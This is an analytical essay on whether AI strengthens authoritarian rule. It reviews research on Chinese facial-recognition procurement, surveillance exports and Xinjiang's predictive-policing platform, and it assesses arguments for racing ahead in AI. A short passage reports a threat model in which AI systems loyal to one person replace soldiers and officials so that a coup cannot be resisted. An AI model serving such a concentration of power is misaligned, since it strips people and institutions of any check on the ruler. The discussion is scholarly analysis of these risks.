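# Authoritarian power, the AI race and the case for accelerating AI through the market

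## The arguments and what they assume

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need human judgement, such as recognising a face, reading a message or planning an operation. Much of the political debate about AI concerns authoritarian states, whose rulers cannot lose power in a free election and do not answer to independent courts or a free press. Many people fear that such rulers will use AI to suppress dissent at home. Many also fear that the country with the best AI will dominate the others, and that it could be an authoritarian one. A common answer in the United States is that democracies should let private companies build and deploy AI as fast as they can, as the investor Marc Andreessen argued in a widely read 2023 essay.

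China dominates this debate because both fears apply to it. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, describes it as the only nondemocratic state with everything it needs to build AI surveillance on its own, from Huawei's chips to vast stores of data. Its companies also compete near the front of the field. China is also a fair test of whether algorithmic control works. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that China is the state most likely to have made such control work by now.

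The fear about dissent extends well beyond China, and Russia is the clearest other case. Russian authorities first used surveillance technology to find people who had already joined demonstrations, as The Signal (2023) reported, and after the invasion of Ukraine they used it to intercept protesters on the way. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes a pensioner in Astrakhan who wrote "No to War" on buildings in red marker. He was identified from surveillance footage and sentenced to three years of restricted freedom.

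### The people a ruler cannot do without

Rulers depend on other people to read letters, take down posts, make arrests and shoot into crowds, and any of these people can refuse, go slow, leak or change sides. Small Wars Journal lists jealousy, rivalry and fear among informants' motives, and a report written out of jealousy may contain little useful information for a secret police. The most capable subordinates are also the most dangerous, because the general who wins wars is the one best placed to stage a coup. So rulers have tended to promote loyal but mediocre people and accept the bad government that follows. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off, and Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, asks whether AI offers a way out of it.

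AI might give rulers more control over their officials if it can monitor them. Gunitsky gives the example of China's Zero Trust system, which cross-checked more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments would not tolerate the system and began to roll it back in 2019. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) expects civil servants in democracies to face the same problem. They can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe them, and software that merges scattered records removes that protection.

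AI might instead replace the people who serve an authoritarian government. An article in Foreign Affairs (2020) compared AI surveillance with the methods of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, and observed that nobody has to pay a program to read text messages. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said that some of her presenters are not real people, and she seemed pleased that the police would never search their homes. These presenters also won't protest as Marina Ovsyannikova did when she ran onto a Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, takes the idea to its extreme. It argues that AI systems loyal to one person could fill an army and a civil service, after which strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing. This argument assumes AI that surpasses the top human experts and robots that can stand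 in for soldiers, so it describes a possible future rather than any current police force.

AI currently takes over mostly the surveillance involved in repression, which is a large part of the work. But as Lian (2026) puts it in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, seeing is not enforcing, and the people who enforce can still disobey. After the protests of 2022, Iran's government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but women kept breaking it. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, write that when millions marched in January 2026, the regime survived through live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have exceeded thirty thousand. It still depended on armed men who could have refused to shoot.

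Gunitsky doubts that the dependence ever goes away, because somebody has to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler cannot judge their work. Engineers who fall out with the ruler could delay a critical alert by a few hours. This seems right, but a few hundred engineers are easier to keep happy than a few hundred thousand policemen. When IT specialists began to leave Russia in 2022, the Kremlin offered them deferments from conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes, which many other rulers could also afford to do.

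### What frightened people hide

A ruler also needs to know who opposes him, but people's fear of him makes this hard to find out. In late 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu addressed a crowd that his officials had assembled in Bucharest. He expected support, but the crowd jeered, and within four days he was dead. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called the underlying problem the dictator's dilemma: the more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, which gives him more reason to feel insecure.

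Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned this into a small mathematical model, and their answer is less tidy than Wintrobe's. The ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both see a public signal, say a cheering crowd. A popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular one gets them with probability q, and q rises with repression. If both sides start with a probability p that he is popular, then after hearing cheers they should believe it with probability

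p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If p is 0.3, cheers raise the estimate to 0.81 in a mild regime, where q is 0.1, but only to 0.32 in a harsh one, where q is 0.9. Cheers are therefore nearly worthless as evidence in a harsh regime. But harshness also makes it cheaper to send out the security forces, who are already on the payroll, so a very repressive ruler sends them out every time and doesn't need to know whether the cheers are genuine. The ruler in real danger is a moderately repressive one whose popularity was doubtful to begin with. He gambles that the cheers are genuine while the opposition gambles that they aren't, and sometimes he loses, as Ceauşescu did.

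In this model, AI could make crackdowns even easier, so that a ruler could tolerate not knowing who really supports him. Or it could help him identify the people who are only pretending to support him.

There are reasons to doubt that AI can show repressive states what their people really think. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that the most repressive states will have the worst data, because software learns from what people write and frightened people write less of what they think. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces his summary. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) describes how he tested the idea on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. He scored the posts with a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company and found that self-censorship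 can severely impair an AI that learns from such data. Newer language models learn from far more than one country's posts, so it is unclear how large the effect is today.

Anastasopoulos and Lian add that even an accurate system for detecting threats to a regime would mostly flag innocent people. If a system that is right 99 times in 100 scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, it will catch most of the ten but also flag about ten thousand people who have done nothing. A system that is right 9,999 times in 10,000 would flag only about a hundred innocent people, so their claim that no amount of processing power can change this is too strong. Even with the less accurate system, police who treat a flag as a lead to follow up have cut their search from a million people to about ten thousand. Anastasopoulos and Lian make a better argument that the data are always out of date and inaccurate,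 because people invent slang, leave their phones at home and switch to private chats, while local officials falsify the figures they send upwards.

### Three arguments

The repression argument says that advanced AI lets rulers watch, predict and punish dissent with far fewer people, and so makes their rule harder to end. It needs two premises:

- AI takes over so much of the work of police, soldiers, censors and informants that their refusal no longer threatens the ruler.
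- AI does this work well enough, in spite of false alarms and of people who hide what they think.

AI surveillance can work "well enough" without being very accurate. A regime willing to punish innocent people can tolerate many false alarms, at least until those people get angry. People who believe they are being watched will also censor themselves, even where the cameras don't work. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, and they expect it to collapse once people have seen the system fail. The argument also doesn't require the ruler to have the best AI in the world, only enough AI to control his own population.

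The strategic argument is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train and run them on large numbers of specialised chips, whose processing power is called compute. A country's lead is how long its best models appear before equally capable ones elsewhere, usually measured in months. Other countries can reduce that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to get part of its ability at low cost. They can also use open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run and alter them. A lead in the laboratory does little for an army or an economy until the technology spreads from its inventors into ordinary use, a process called diffusion.

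The argument is that the state which leads in AI gains a large military and economic advantage. This assumes that the leader can turn its lead into power before rivals catch up. If the lead is eight months and the leader's army takes three years to adopt anything new, the rival will have an equally good model long before the leader's soldiers use theirs, and what matters then is who adopts it faster. Those who find the argument convincing usually reply that leads will soon stop shrinking. Forethought expects that once AI surpasses human experts at AI research, the leading project will pull away from the rest. A lead of a few months could then decide a great deal. If leads keep shrinking, it is hard to say what racing would achieve. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* observes that none of the governments and companies in the race has a clear vision of what winning looks like.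 It also warns that a cornered China may look for leverage elsewhere, including in the Taiwan Strait.

The acceleration argument builds on the other two. It says that democracies should prevent authoritarian dominance by letting companies develop and deploy AI as fast as possible, and it takes four premises to get there:

- Rivals will not slow down if democracies do.
- Faster private development enlarges the democratic lead.
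- A democratic lead actually restrains what authoritarian states do with AI.
- Speed costs less than it gains.

The argument needs all four claims, but people who find it obvious have often thought hard about only the one about rivals. Even if that claim is true, the lead might not grow, because everything the leader builds could reach the rival a few months later through distillation or open-weight models.

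The claim about restraint needs more scrutiny, because it is unclear how a better American model would stop a Chinese police station from using the cameras it already has. One possible mechanism is that most autocracies cannot build frontier systems and will have to rent them, which gives the supplier leverage. Gunitsky cites an American export-control order of June 2026 that barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, after which the company shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30. But suppliers have no such leverage over China, which builds its own systems. Progress at the frontier may even help rulers elsewhere. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, observe that as advanced models become cheaper to run, states with little capacity can afford tools of repression that they could not have used before.

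The risks of accelerating AI include accidents, misuse and the concentration of power, in which a small group in a government or company gains control that others can no longer check or reverse. Democracies face this last risk too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. People who believe in the race can still see risks in speed. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, wants the United States to stay ahead of China but also wants to keep AI from concentrating too much power in corporations and the state, according to GZERO Media.

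### Four policies

People who accept much of this still disagree about what to do. One policy is to speed up and sell widely, including to China. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip designer Nvidia, supports this policy, arguing that Chinese developers who build on American chips will stay dependent on them.

Others want to speed up AI development but deny China the chips through export controls. These legally limit the sale of advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to named countries. Anthropic argues for such controls in its paper on where the race may stand in 2028. Supporters of the controls disagree with Huang about whether selling chips to China would widen the lead or lose it.

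Another option is to slow down without giving up the lead. If the best American models are some months ahead, American companies could spend part of that time on safety and still be in front. Deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping development is called pacing, and Amodei proposed a form of it in September 2026. His company, Anthropic, favours both pacing and chip controls. The two are consistent because the controls are supposed to lengthen the lead that pacing would use up.

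Finally, states could negotiate mutual restraint. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, want an international treaty that includes China and bans building superhuman AI. They deny that a rival's conduct is fixed in advance, and argue that China might slow down if the United States did the same and each could check on the other. The acceleration argument, in its usual form, does not address whether such checks are possible.

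## Facial recognition in Chinese cities: procurement, protest and export

People who argue over these four policies usually describe the danger through anecdotes, such as the one about the pensioner in Astrakhan. An anecdote can show that a police force uses AI, but not that the police would have done worse without it. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman have come closest to measuring the difference AI makes. They traced facial recognition software from the Chinese police departments that bought it, through the companies that made it, to those companies' later foreign customers.

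### What the police bought, and when

For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues took nearly three million contracts signed between 2013 and 2019 from the Chinese finance ministry's database of government purchases. They matched these to 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition software and found about 28,000 contracts with police departments and other security bodies. In one, from August 2018, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

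Their record of unrest comes from GDELT, a project that uses software to pick out events from news reports around the world. The record lists 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. The third dataset covers the companies' export deals and their new software, which Chinese firms must register with the government. They then compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter.

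They first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely figures spread around their average), police purchases of the technology rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. That is roughly 18 more incidents followed by 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per prefecture each quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the video the software needs.

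Some third factor, such as a booming local economy, might bring both protests and bigger police budgets. The study uses the weather to address this problem. Suppose people are protesting somewhere in China on a given day, and a thunderstorm is passing over one city but not another. The storm changes the odds of a protest in the first city, but it gives the police there no obvious separate reason to buy facial recognition. If purchases still follow the unrest that weather helps predict, the unrest probably caused them. Nobody knows in advance which kinds of weather matter in such a large country, so the study used LASSO, a statistical procedure that keeps only the useful predictors, to choose among 18 weather measures and their combinations. The strongest predictor combined thunder with unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. Storms can also hurt local incomes and tax revenue, but the result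 held after accounting for both.

The weather test gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38, but these figures come from a single random division of the data. When the authors repeated the main test with a hundred different divisions, the median result was 0.24. The test therefore supports the claim that unrest leads to buying, but the true effect is probably closer to the 0.20 found in the simple comparison.

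Police departments that bought the software also hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of those hires worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is direct evidence for the first premise of the repression argument, but it is limited because it covers new hires and not the size of the whole force.

### Whether the purchases reduced unrest

It is harder to tell whether the software works. Places with more unrest buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and his co-authors instead used the weather, which makes unrest more likely in some quarters regardless of what a city's police have bought. If the software helps the police, the same weather should lead to less unrest in cities that have more of it.

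Leaving aside the fixed differences between places and between quarters, their main estimate is

unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.01 × AI − 0.23 × (weather × AI).

In prefectures where the local police had built up an average stock of facial recognition contracts, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the same weather raised unrest by only 0.69, a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both software and cameras. Cameras without the software had no such effect.

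The authors tried several other explanations:

- Well-run cities might both buy new technology and have calmer citizens. But AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no detectable difference to unrest.
- Cities with recent unrest might have cracked down in other ways. But past unrest did not change how a city responded to the weather, and the result hardly moved when the authors allowed for police hiring.
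- Ambitious officials might buy AI and suppress protest by other means as well. But cities whose leaders had better prospects of promotion responded no differently.

These checks make the result more believable, though the estimate is not very precise. The simplest version is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds, while the version that accounts for population meets a stricter one.

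The middle term of the equation shows that, in average weather, more AI made almost no difference to unrest. Places with more software and cameras together even had more recorded unrest in such weather, perhaps because troubled places buy more of both. So the technology seems to reduce unrest when it is likely, without making a city calmer in general. That may be enough for a ruler, since a single hostile crowd brought down Ceauşescu.

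These results depend on press reports of unrest. If police who buy better technology also get better at keeping protests out of the news, recorded unrest would fall while real unrest stayed the same. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally allowed news of local unrest, and some scholars think the central government finds it useful for monitoring local officials. The counts also match those from other sources, including Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster. The results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably do not treat alike. Censorship is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it could explain part of it.

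The study covers a narrow technology over a short period. Facial recognition can pick a known face out of a crowd, but it can't read messages or summarise a file on a suspect, as language models now can. The data on contracts end in 2019 and the data on unrest in 2020. The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which made up almost 40 percent of police AI contracts in Xinjiang, the region best known for predictive policing. The study claims only that AI is one component of China's power to coerce its people, and denies that it is the main reason for the country's political stability.

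### The firms that won the contracts

Economists have long expected autocracies to be bad at innovation. Growth can create rich and independent people who threaten the ruler, and entrepreneurs invest less when the state can seize what they build. If this holds for AI, democracies might not need to race very hard, because repression would slow their rivals.

Beraja and his co-authors studied Chinese facial recognition companies that won their first government contract from security bodies in places with recent unrest. Over the next two years, these companies produced about ten more pieces of software than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers, such as shops, and three or four were for governments. Before the contracts, these companies had not been producing software any faster than other firms.

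To test whether any government contract would have had the same effect, the authors compared these firms with others that won contracts in equally restless places, but from public bodies outside the security services. The police suppliers were still almost ten products ahead. When the authors adjusted for the size of the firm and the value of the contract, however, the gap fell to about four and they could no longer rule out chance. They argue that this adjustment goes too far, since large contracts are one way police work helps a company. That is fair, but it leaves open how much of the benefit came simply from the money. When they used weather to predict the unrest, the gap after the same adjustment was also about four, but it was unlikely to be due to chance.

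Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tried to separate the money from the data. A company that works for the police may get access to street video of people's faces from many angles, which few private firms could collect. The company can use that video, or the software it trains on it, to build a product for a chain of shops. But the work also keeps engineers busy who could have been building commercial products. In the authors' model, a firm's commercial output q depends on government data d, private data p, inputs s that serve both kinds of work, and inputs n, such as staff, that can serve only one at a time. The effect of more government data is then

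Δq/Δd = ∂q/∂d + (∂q/∂p)(Δp/Δd) + (∂q/∂s)(Δs/Δd) + (∂q/∂n)(Δn/Δd).

The first term is the direct benefit of the data. The third is usually positive too, because a firm that handles a lot of video gets better at managing large datasets. The other two can be negative, since the firm may use government data in place of its own and may move engineers to police work. The total could therefore be positive, zero or negative, and we need evidence to tell which.

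The researchers compared police contracts in prefectures that had bought more than the median number of high-resolution cameras, which they called data-rich, with contracts in prefectures that had bought fewer, which they called data-scarce. Firms with data-rich contracts went on to produce about two more commercial products over three years than the other firms. They also produced more for the government, so the police work did not crowd out their commercial work. The researchers concluded that capital, reputation and connections with local officials could not explain the gap. But they inferred access to data from the number of cameras in a prefecture and did not observe which files a company received.

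Both studies count registered products, which can be trivial. *AI-tocracy* gets similar results when it counts only new releases and major upgrades, but the paper describes most of these products as small inventions that do not shift the frontier very far. It also sorts software by customer using a machine-learning model that was only 72 percent accurate, so the split between commercial and government products is rough. Exports are another sign of quality. Firms that won police contracts after unrest became 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, which is a large effect given that only 1 percent of such firms exported anything between 2014 and 2021. When an American government agency ranked facial recognition algorithms by accuracy, Chinese firms took the top four places.

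### A cycle of repression and innovation

"AI-tocracy" combines these findings into a cycle. Unrest leads the police to buy AI, the contracts help companies make better AI, and better AI helps the police contain unrest. The paper uses its title as the name for a regime that settles into this pattern. It suggests that such a regime might even protect entrepreneurs, since a ruler who depends on their products has a reason not to seize their companies. It also cites Soviet aerospace and the chemical industry of imperial Germany as precedents, where undemocratic governments paid for advanced technology that made them stronger.

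The evidence is stronger for each step of the cycle than for the cycle as a whole. Nobody has shown that the additional software written after one wave of protests made the police more effective in the next. The cycle may also weaken itself, because AI that prevents unrest removes one reason to buy more AI. The evidence is also limited to facial recognition. There was no sign that companies without contracts suffered, but the data could not show whether the contracts drew engineers away from medicine or robotics.

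It is also unclear how much of the benefit to companies comes from repression. The paper compares police contracts signed after unrest with those signed in calmer times, and finds that the contracts signed after unrest led to at least as much commercial software. A political motive therefore did no harm, but companies also benefited without one. They gained from having a large government customer and probably from its data. A democracy can offer both, and the paper itself cites DARPA, the American military research agency whose work led to the internet. In principle a democracy could open its health or traffic records to companies on similar terms, although its courts and voters may object to sharing video of everyone who walks down a street. In a summary for VoxChina, the researchers write that the state's interest in surveillance fits well with promoting AI, but potentially at the expense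 of privacy.

These studies undermine the hope that repression will hold China back, but they do not show that China has an advantage other countries cannot copy. They also fit poorly with the acceleration argument, which credits private companies with the fastest progress. Many of the Chinese companies were private, but they improved after the state gave them work.

The lesson may not apply to language models. Facial recognition suits a surveillance state unusually well because the police own the best training data. Language models learn mostly from text, and Eddie Yang's test on Weibo posts suggested that self-censorship makes text less useful for training.

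### Who buys it abroad

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) used company announcements and news reports to collect international sales of surveillance technology between 2008 and 2021. They found 1,488 deals among the hundred largest economies. China sold the most, with 238 deals in 83 countries, followed by the United States with 211 deals in 57.

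China's share was therefore only about one deal in six, less than many accounts of its surveillance exports suggest. China stands out for its specialisation in surveillance AI. Allowing for income and distance, it was far more likely than other countries to export surveillance AI, but no more likely to export 16 other categories of advanced goods, including robots and genomic products.

They divided the buyers into mature democracies on one side, and weak democracies and autocracies on the other, using a common index of how democratic a country is. The average country in each group made the following number of deals:

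| Seller | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI overall as weak democracies and autocracies, mainly because they are richer. Weak democracies and autocracies bought more of it from China. With income and distance taken into account, and compared with China's other advanced exports, they were about 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China. American exports showed no such pattern. Because the figures combine weak democracies and autocracies, we can't tell from them whether weak democracies favor Chinese suppliers as much as autocracies do.

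The paper tests two innocent explanations for this pattern and finds support for neither. Chinese aid, which might lead countries to buy Chinese cameras, made no difference. Nor did the pattern begin with American companies refusing to sell to repressive governments. China's sales already leaned towards weak democracies and autocracies before 2018, when the first of various restrictions by IBM, Microsoft and Google was adopted. The paper could not test whether Chinese products are cheaper or whether Beijing subsidises the sales.

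Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. Their purchases had not been rising beforehand. They did not buy more American surveillance AI or more of China's other advanced goods, and mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. The obvious interpretation is that governments worried about unrest buy surveillance AI to help them keep control.

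But the measure of unrest in this study is much broader than the one used for China. It includes coercion, investigations and sanctions as well as protests. One headline counted as unrest reports that police in Laos arrested eight activists who were planning protests. Since a crackdown can count as unrest, some of these governments may have bought cameras while they were already repressing people, rather than in response to a protest that had surprised them.

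### After the purchase

The study also found that, among 46 weak democracies and autocracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw the quality of their elections fall further between the mid-2000s and about 2020. Mature democracies that bought it showed no clear decline. The index of election quality covers whether the opposition can run without harassment, whether the media are biased, whether voting is peaceful and whether monitors are present.

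Democratisation was also rarer among the heavy buyers. One of the 21 weak democracies and autocracies that bought more than the median amount during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. If the purchases made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine.

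The main objection to blaming the technology is that these governments were already inclined to repress. A president who plans to rig the next election has good reason to buy cameras first, but would have rigged it without them. Several of Beraja and colleagues' own results point in this direction. In years of unrest, governments also bought more Chinese weapons, while Chinese investment in roads and other construction did not rise. Elections also got worse in countries that bought American surveillance AI during unrest, by about as much as with Chinese AI, though that estimate is much less certain. The researchers accept the point and write that the imports and the decline may both result from a decision to tighten political control.

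Despite this objection, a ruler who wants to repress still gains if the tools work, and the Chinese evidence suggests that they work to some extent. They may not work as well elsewhere. In China, cameras helped the police only when combined with the software, and the police hired more desk staff as they bought AI. A government that buys the cameras but neglects the software and staff may get little for its money.

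If the purchases do help repressive governments, exporting countries could restrict the trade. The authors suggest rules modelled on those for goods with both military and civilian uses, or for goods that cause pollution or are made with child labour. In a newspaper commentary, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) add that such rules need careful design, because facial recognition can also benefit consumers and firms. But China, the largest exporter, has little reason to join. Rules that bind only democracies would stop some sales, though governments could still buy the technology from China.

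American companies winning this market from Chinese ones might not help either. The case for acceleration depends on a democratic lead restraining what authoritarian states do with AI. But the United States was already a close second to China in exporting facial recognition, and governments that bought from it during unrest seem to have treated their elections no better than those that bought from China.

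## Predictive policing in Xinjiang

The protest study leaves out much of what the police bought in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. The authorities there went beyond recognising faces and tried to find disloyal people before they had done anything. The government presents this as a response to terrorism. According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, Uyghurs rioted in the regional capital in 2009, killing nearly 200 people, and from 2013 some carried out deadly attacks in several Chinese cities.

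The main tool was the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system that combines records on residents and alerts officials to suspicious ones. CETC, a state-owned defence contractor, supplied it. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (May 2019). Human Rights Watch had obtained a copy of the phone app officials used to communicate with the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered it. The investigators never logged in, so they could see the app's forms and instructions but not the central system or its data.

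### From a phone call to a camp

The platform gathered data on everyone in the region. Cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones recorded where people went. Petrol stations made drivers swipe their identity cards, and the platform drew on records of electricity use. During home visits and street checks, officials manually added other details, including people's height, blood type, religion and bank account. The platform filed each entry under the person's national identity number.

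Much of the system then seems to have worked through simple rules. If the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, an official was told to find out why. People also attracted attention by using an unusual amount of electricity, staying abroad too long or leaving their registered district without permission. The app listed 51 suspect internet tools, including WhatsApp. Some people came under suspicion only because a relative had a new phone number.

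James Mulvenon, an American intelligence contractor who examined leaked documents about the platform, called it a "cybernetic brain" that substitutes AI for human judgement. The app's code suggests a cruder system that runs mostly on rules and databases and would not need a frontier model, though the central system may contain more than the app reveals.

Each alert required an official to question the person or their relatives and fill in a form. For high electricity use, the explanations to choose from included new appliances, building work and farming, along with an option for no explanation. The official then recorded whether the police should investigate further. At checkpoints, the platform matched people by their identity cards, their faces or the codes that identify their phones. The officer's screen then showed an instruction to collect information, hold the person for questioning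 or arrest them at once.

Some people lost their freedom of movement without going to a camp. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall shortly after his release from police detention. The police told him to stay away from public places.

Police and other officials decided who went to the "political education" camps, apparently without prosecutors or courts. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) examines these decisions using a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of them as close relatives. The platform had flagged one woman on the list for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which her sister answered when researchers rang it.

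The authorities detained other people on the list for reasons that included studying the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off a phone and being young. They cited terrorism or extremism in about a tenth of cases, but did not accuse any of these people of committing or plotting violence. About four in five of them were on the list because of a relative.

### One week in June 2017

The Aksu list contains only people whom the authorities detained, so it can't show how often a flag led to detention. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's secret *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) gives a better idea. It is one of the China Cables, the documents that Mulvenon examined, and covers four southern prefectures from 19 to 25 June 2017, when the platform flagged 24,412 people. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", which meant the camps. They criminally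 detained another 706, put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and could not yet detain 5,508.

Two-thirds of the people flagged therefore lost their liberty. Excluding the 5,508 whom officials could not detain, the share rises to 87 percent. The four groups cover all but 419 of the people flagged, so checks could have cleared very few. The bulletin's figures for individual prefectures don't all add up to its totals, so 419 is approximate, but the error would have to be large to change this conclusion.

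In the bulletin, the leadership still complained of half-hearted checks, of people who had moved away and of public officials and students who were "difficult to handle", and it ordered more visits to households. Four days later, *Bulletin No. 20* reported that 1,869,310 Uyghurs in Xinjiang had used a particular file-sharing app. The platform had picked out 40,557 of them who had also been flagged for other reasons. Local officials had three days to check them one by one, and were to send anyone they could not clear of suspicion to "concentrated training".

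China's embassy in London said that no such documents exist. Mulvenon replied, in effect, that the documents match the format of classified Chinese papers in every respect. Their contents also fit both the app and the Aksu list.

### Who did the work

All this took many people. In the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief, Zenz and Leibold (2017) counted 90,866 security jobs that Xinjiang advertised between August 2016 and July 2017, nearly twelve times as many as in 2009. About 95 percent were for assistant police, who were poorly trained and traditionally badly paid. They were to staff an estimated 7,500 street-corner police stations. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Policing East Turkistan* cites a conservative estimate of 478 police and security staff per 100,000 people in 2017, compared with 212 in China as a whole. The authorities had also sent 200,000 officials and state employees to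 visit people at home and monitor them.

In the protest study, police departments hired fewer people after they bought facial recognition, but in Xinjiang the workforce grew along with the technology. One likely reason is that facial recognition can save an officer from watching a screen, while a platform that flags 24,412 people in a week creates an investigation for each of them. The platform extended human repression much more than it replaced it, which counts against the first premise of the repression argument.

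Officials could still avoid some of this work. One told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that colleagues could not finish their checks if they took them all seriously. When the platform lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields, and if he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. This reduced the number of people they reported, but it came after a long period of arrests, too late for many of those already in the camps. At one stage the official's unit had quotas to fill and picked up drunkards, lazy people and people who argued with their neighbours, then accused them of extremism.

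The platform also helped superiors control these officials. Human Rights Watch found that the app recorded an officer's location with each report and scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. Officials from ethnic minorities had particular reason to worry, because the authorities running the same campaign detained people in government whom they considered disloyal.

More capable AI could make the checking much cheaper. A language model could phone residents, question them in Uyghur, compare their answers with their phones' movements and summarise the results for the police. It could also flag an official who claimed to have visited forty homes but had never left the office. The state would then need fewer people to make home visits, and those people would find it harder to fake them. It would still need people to make arrests and guard camps, but even partial automation could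 make such a campaign easier to sustain.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

The platform's accuracy is unknown, but an invented example gives a sense of how many people a fairly good tool could wrongly flag across a whole region. Suppose that one person in 1,000 in a population of 25 million is a real opponent of the government. The tool catches 90 percent of these opponents and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. The share of flagged people who are real opponents is then

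(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.018.

The tool flags about 1.27 million people, and fewer than 2 percent of them are opponents. The government could choose a stricter setting, which flags fewer innocent people but misses more opponents. The figures in this table are all illustrative:

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents caught | 90% | 50% |
| Others wrongly flagged | 5% | 0.5% |
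| People flagged | 1,271,250 | 137,375 |
| Real opponents among them | 22,500 (1.8%) | 12,500 (9.1%) |
| Opponents missed | 2,500 | 12,500 |

The loose setting catches 10,000 more opponents but also flags about 1.12 million more innocent people. A government that detains everyone flagged will prefer it if missing one opponent seems worse than locking up 112 innocent people. No democratic government could defend that trade, but the bulletins suggest that Xinjiang's leaders were willing to make a similar one. The camps held up to a million people, according to estimates that Human Rights Watch considers credible.

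Chinese officials may not have regarded most of these detentions as mistakes. The camps were supposed to change how people thought, and officials treated ordinary religious practice as a sign of disloyalty. If the aim was to indoctrinate much of an ethnic group, a peaceful Uyghur who studied the Quran was an intended target, so a high false-positive rate would not show that the system had failed to do what the state wanted.

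### Does AI mislead the ruler?

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that false alarms eventually harm a regime. They call the choice of how readily to flag people the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Flagging people too readily gives the police too many useless leads and angers people by teaching them that obedience won't keep them safe. If the system flags too few, opponents can organise unseen. Anastasopoulos and Lian deny that better software would remove the dilemma. They expect regimes to tighten control at sensitive moments and then abruptly loosen it after a backlash, a pattern they call threshold whiplash.

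Their main example is China's zero-covid policy. A green, yellow or red health code on people's phones determined whether they could travel or leave home. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Demonstrations against the controls spread across the country that November. The government abandoned most of the controls in December, but it also detained some protesters.

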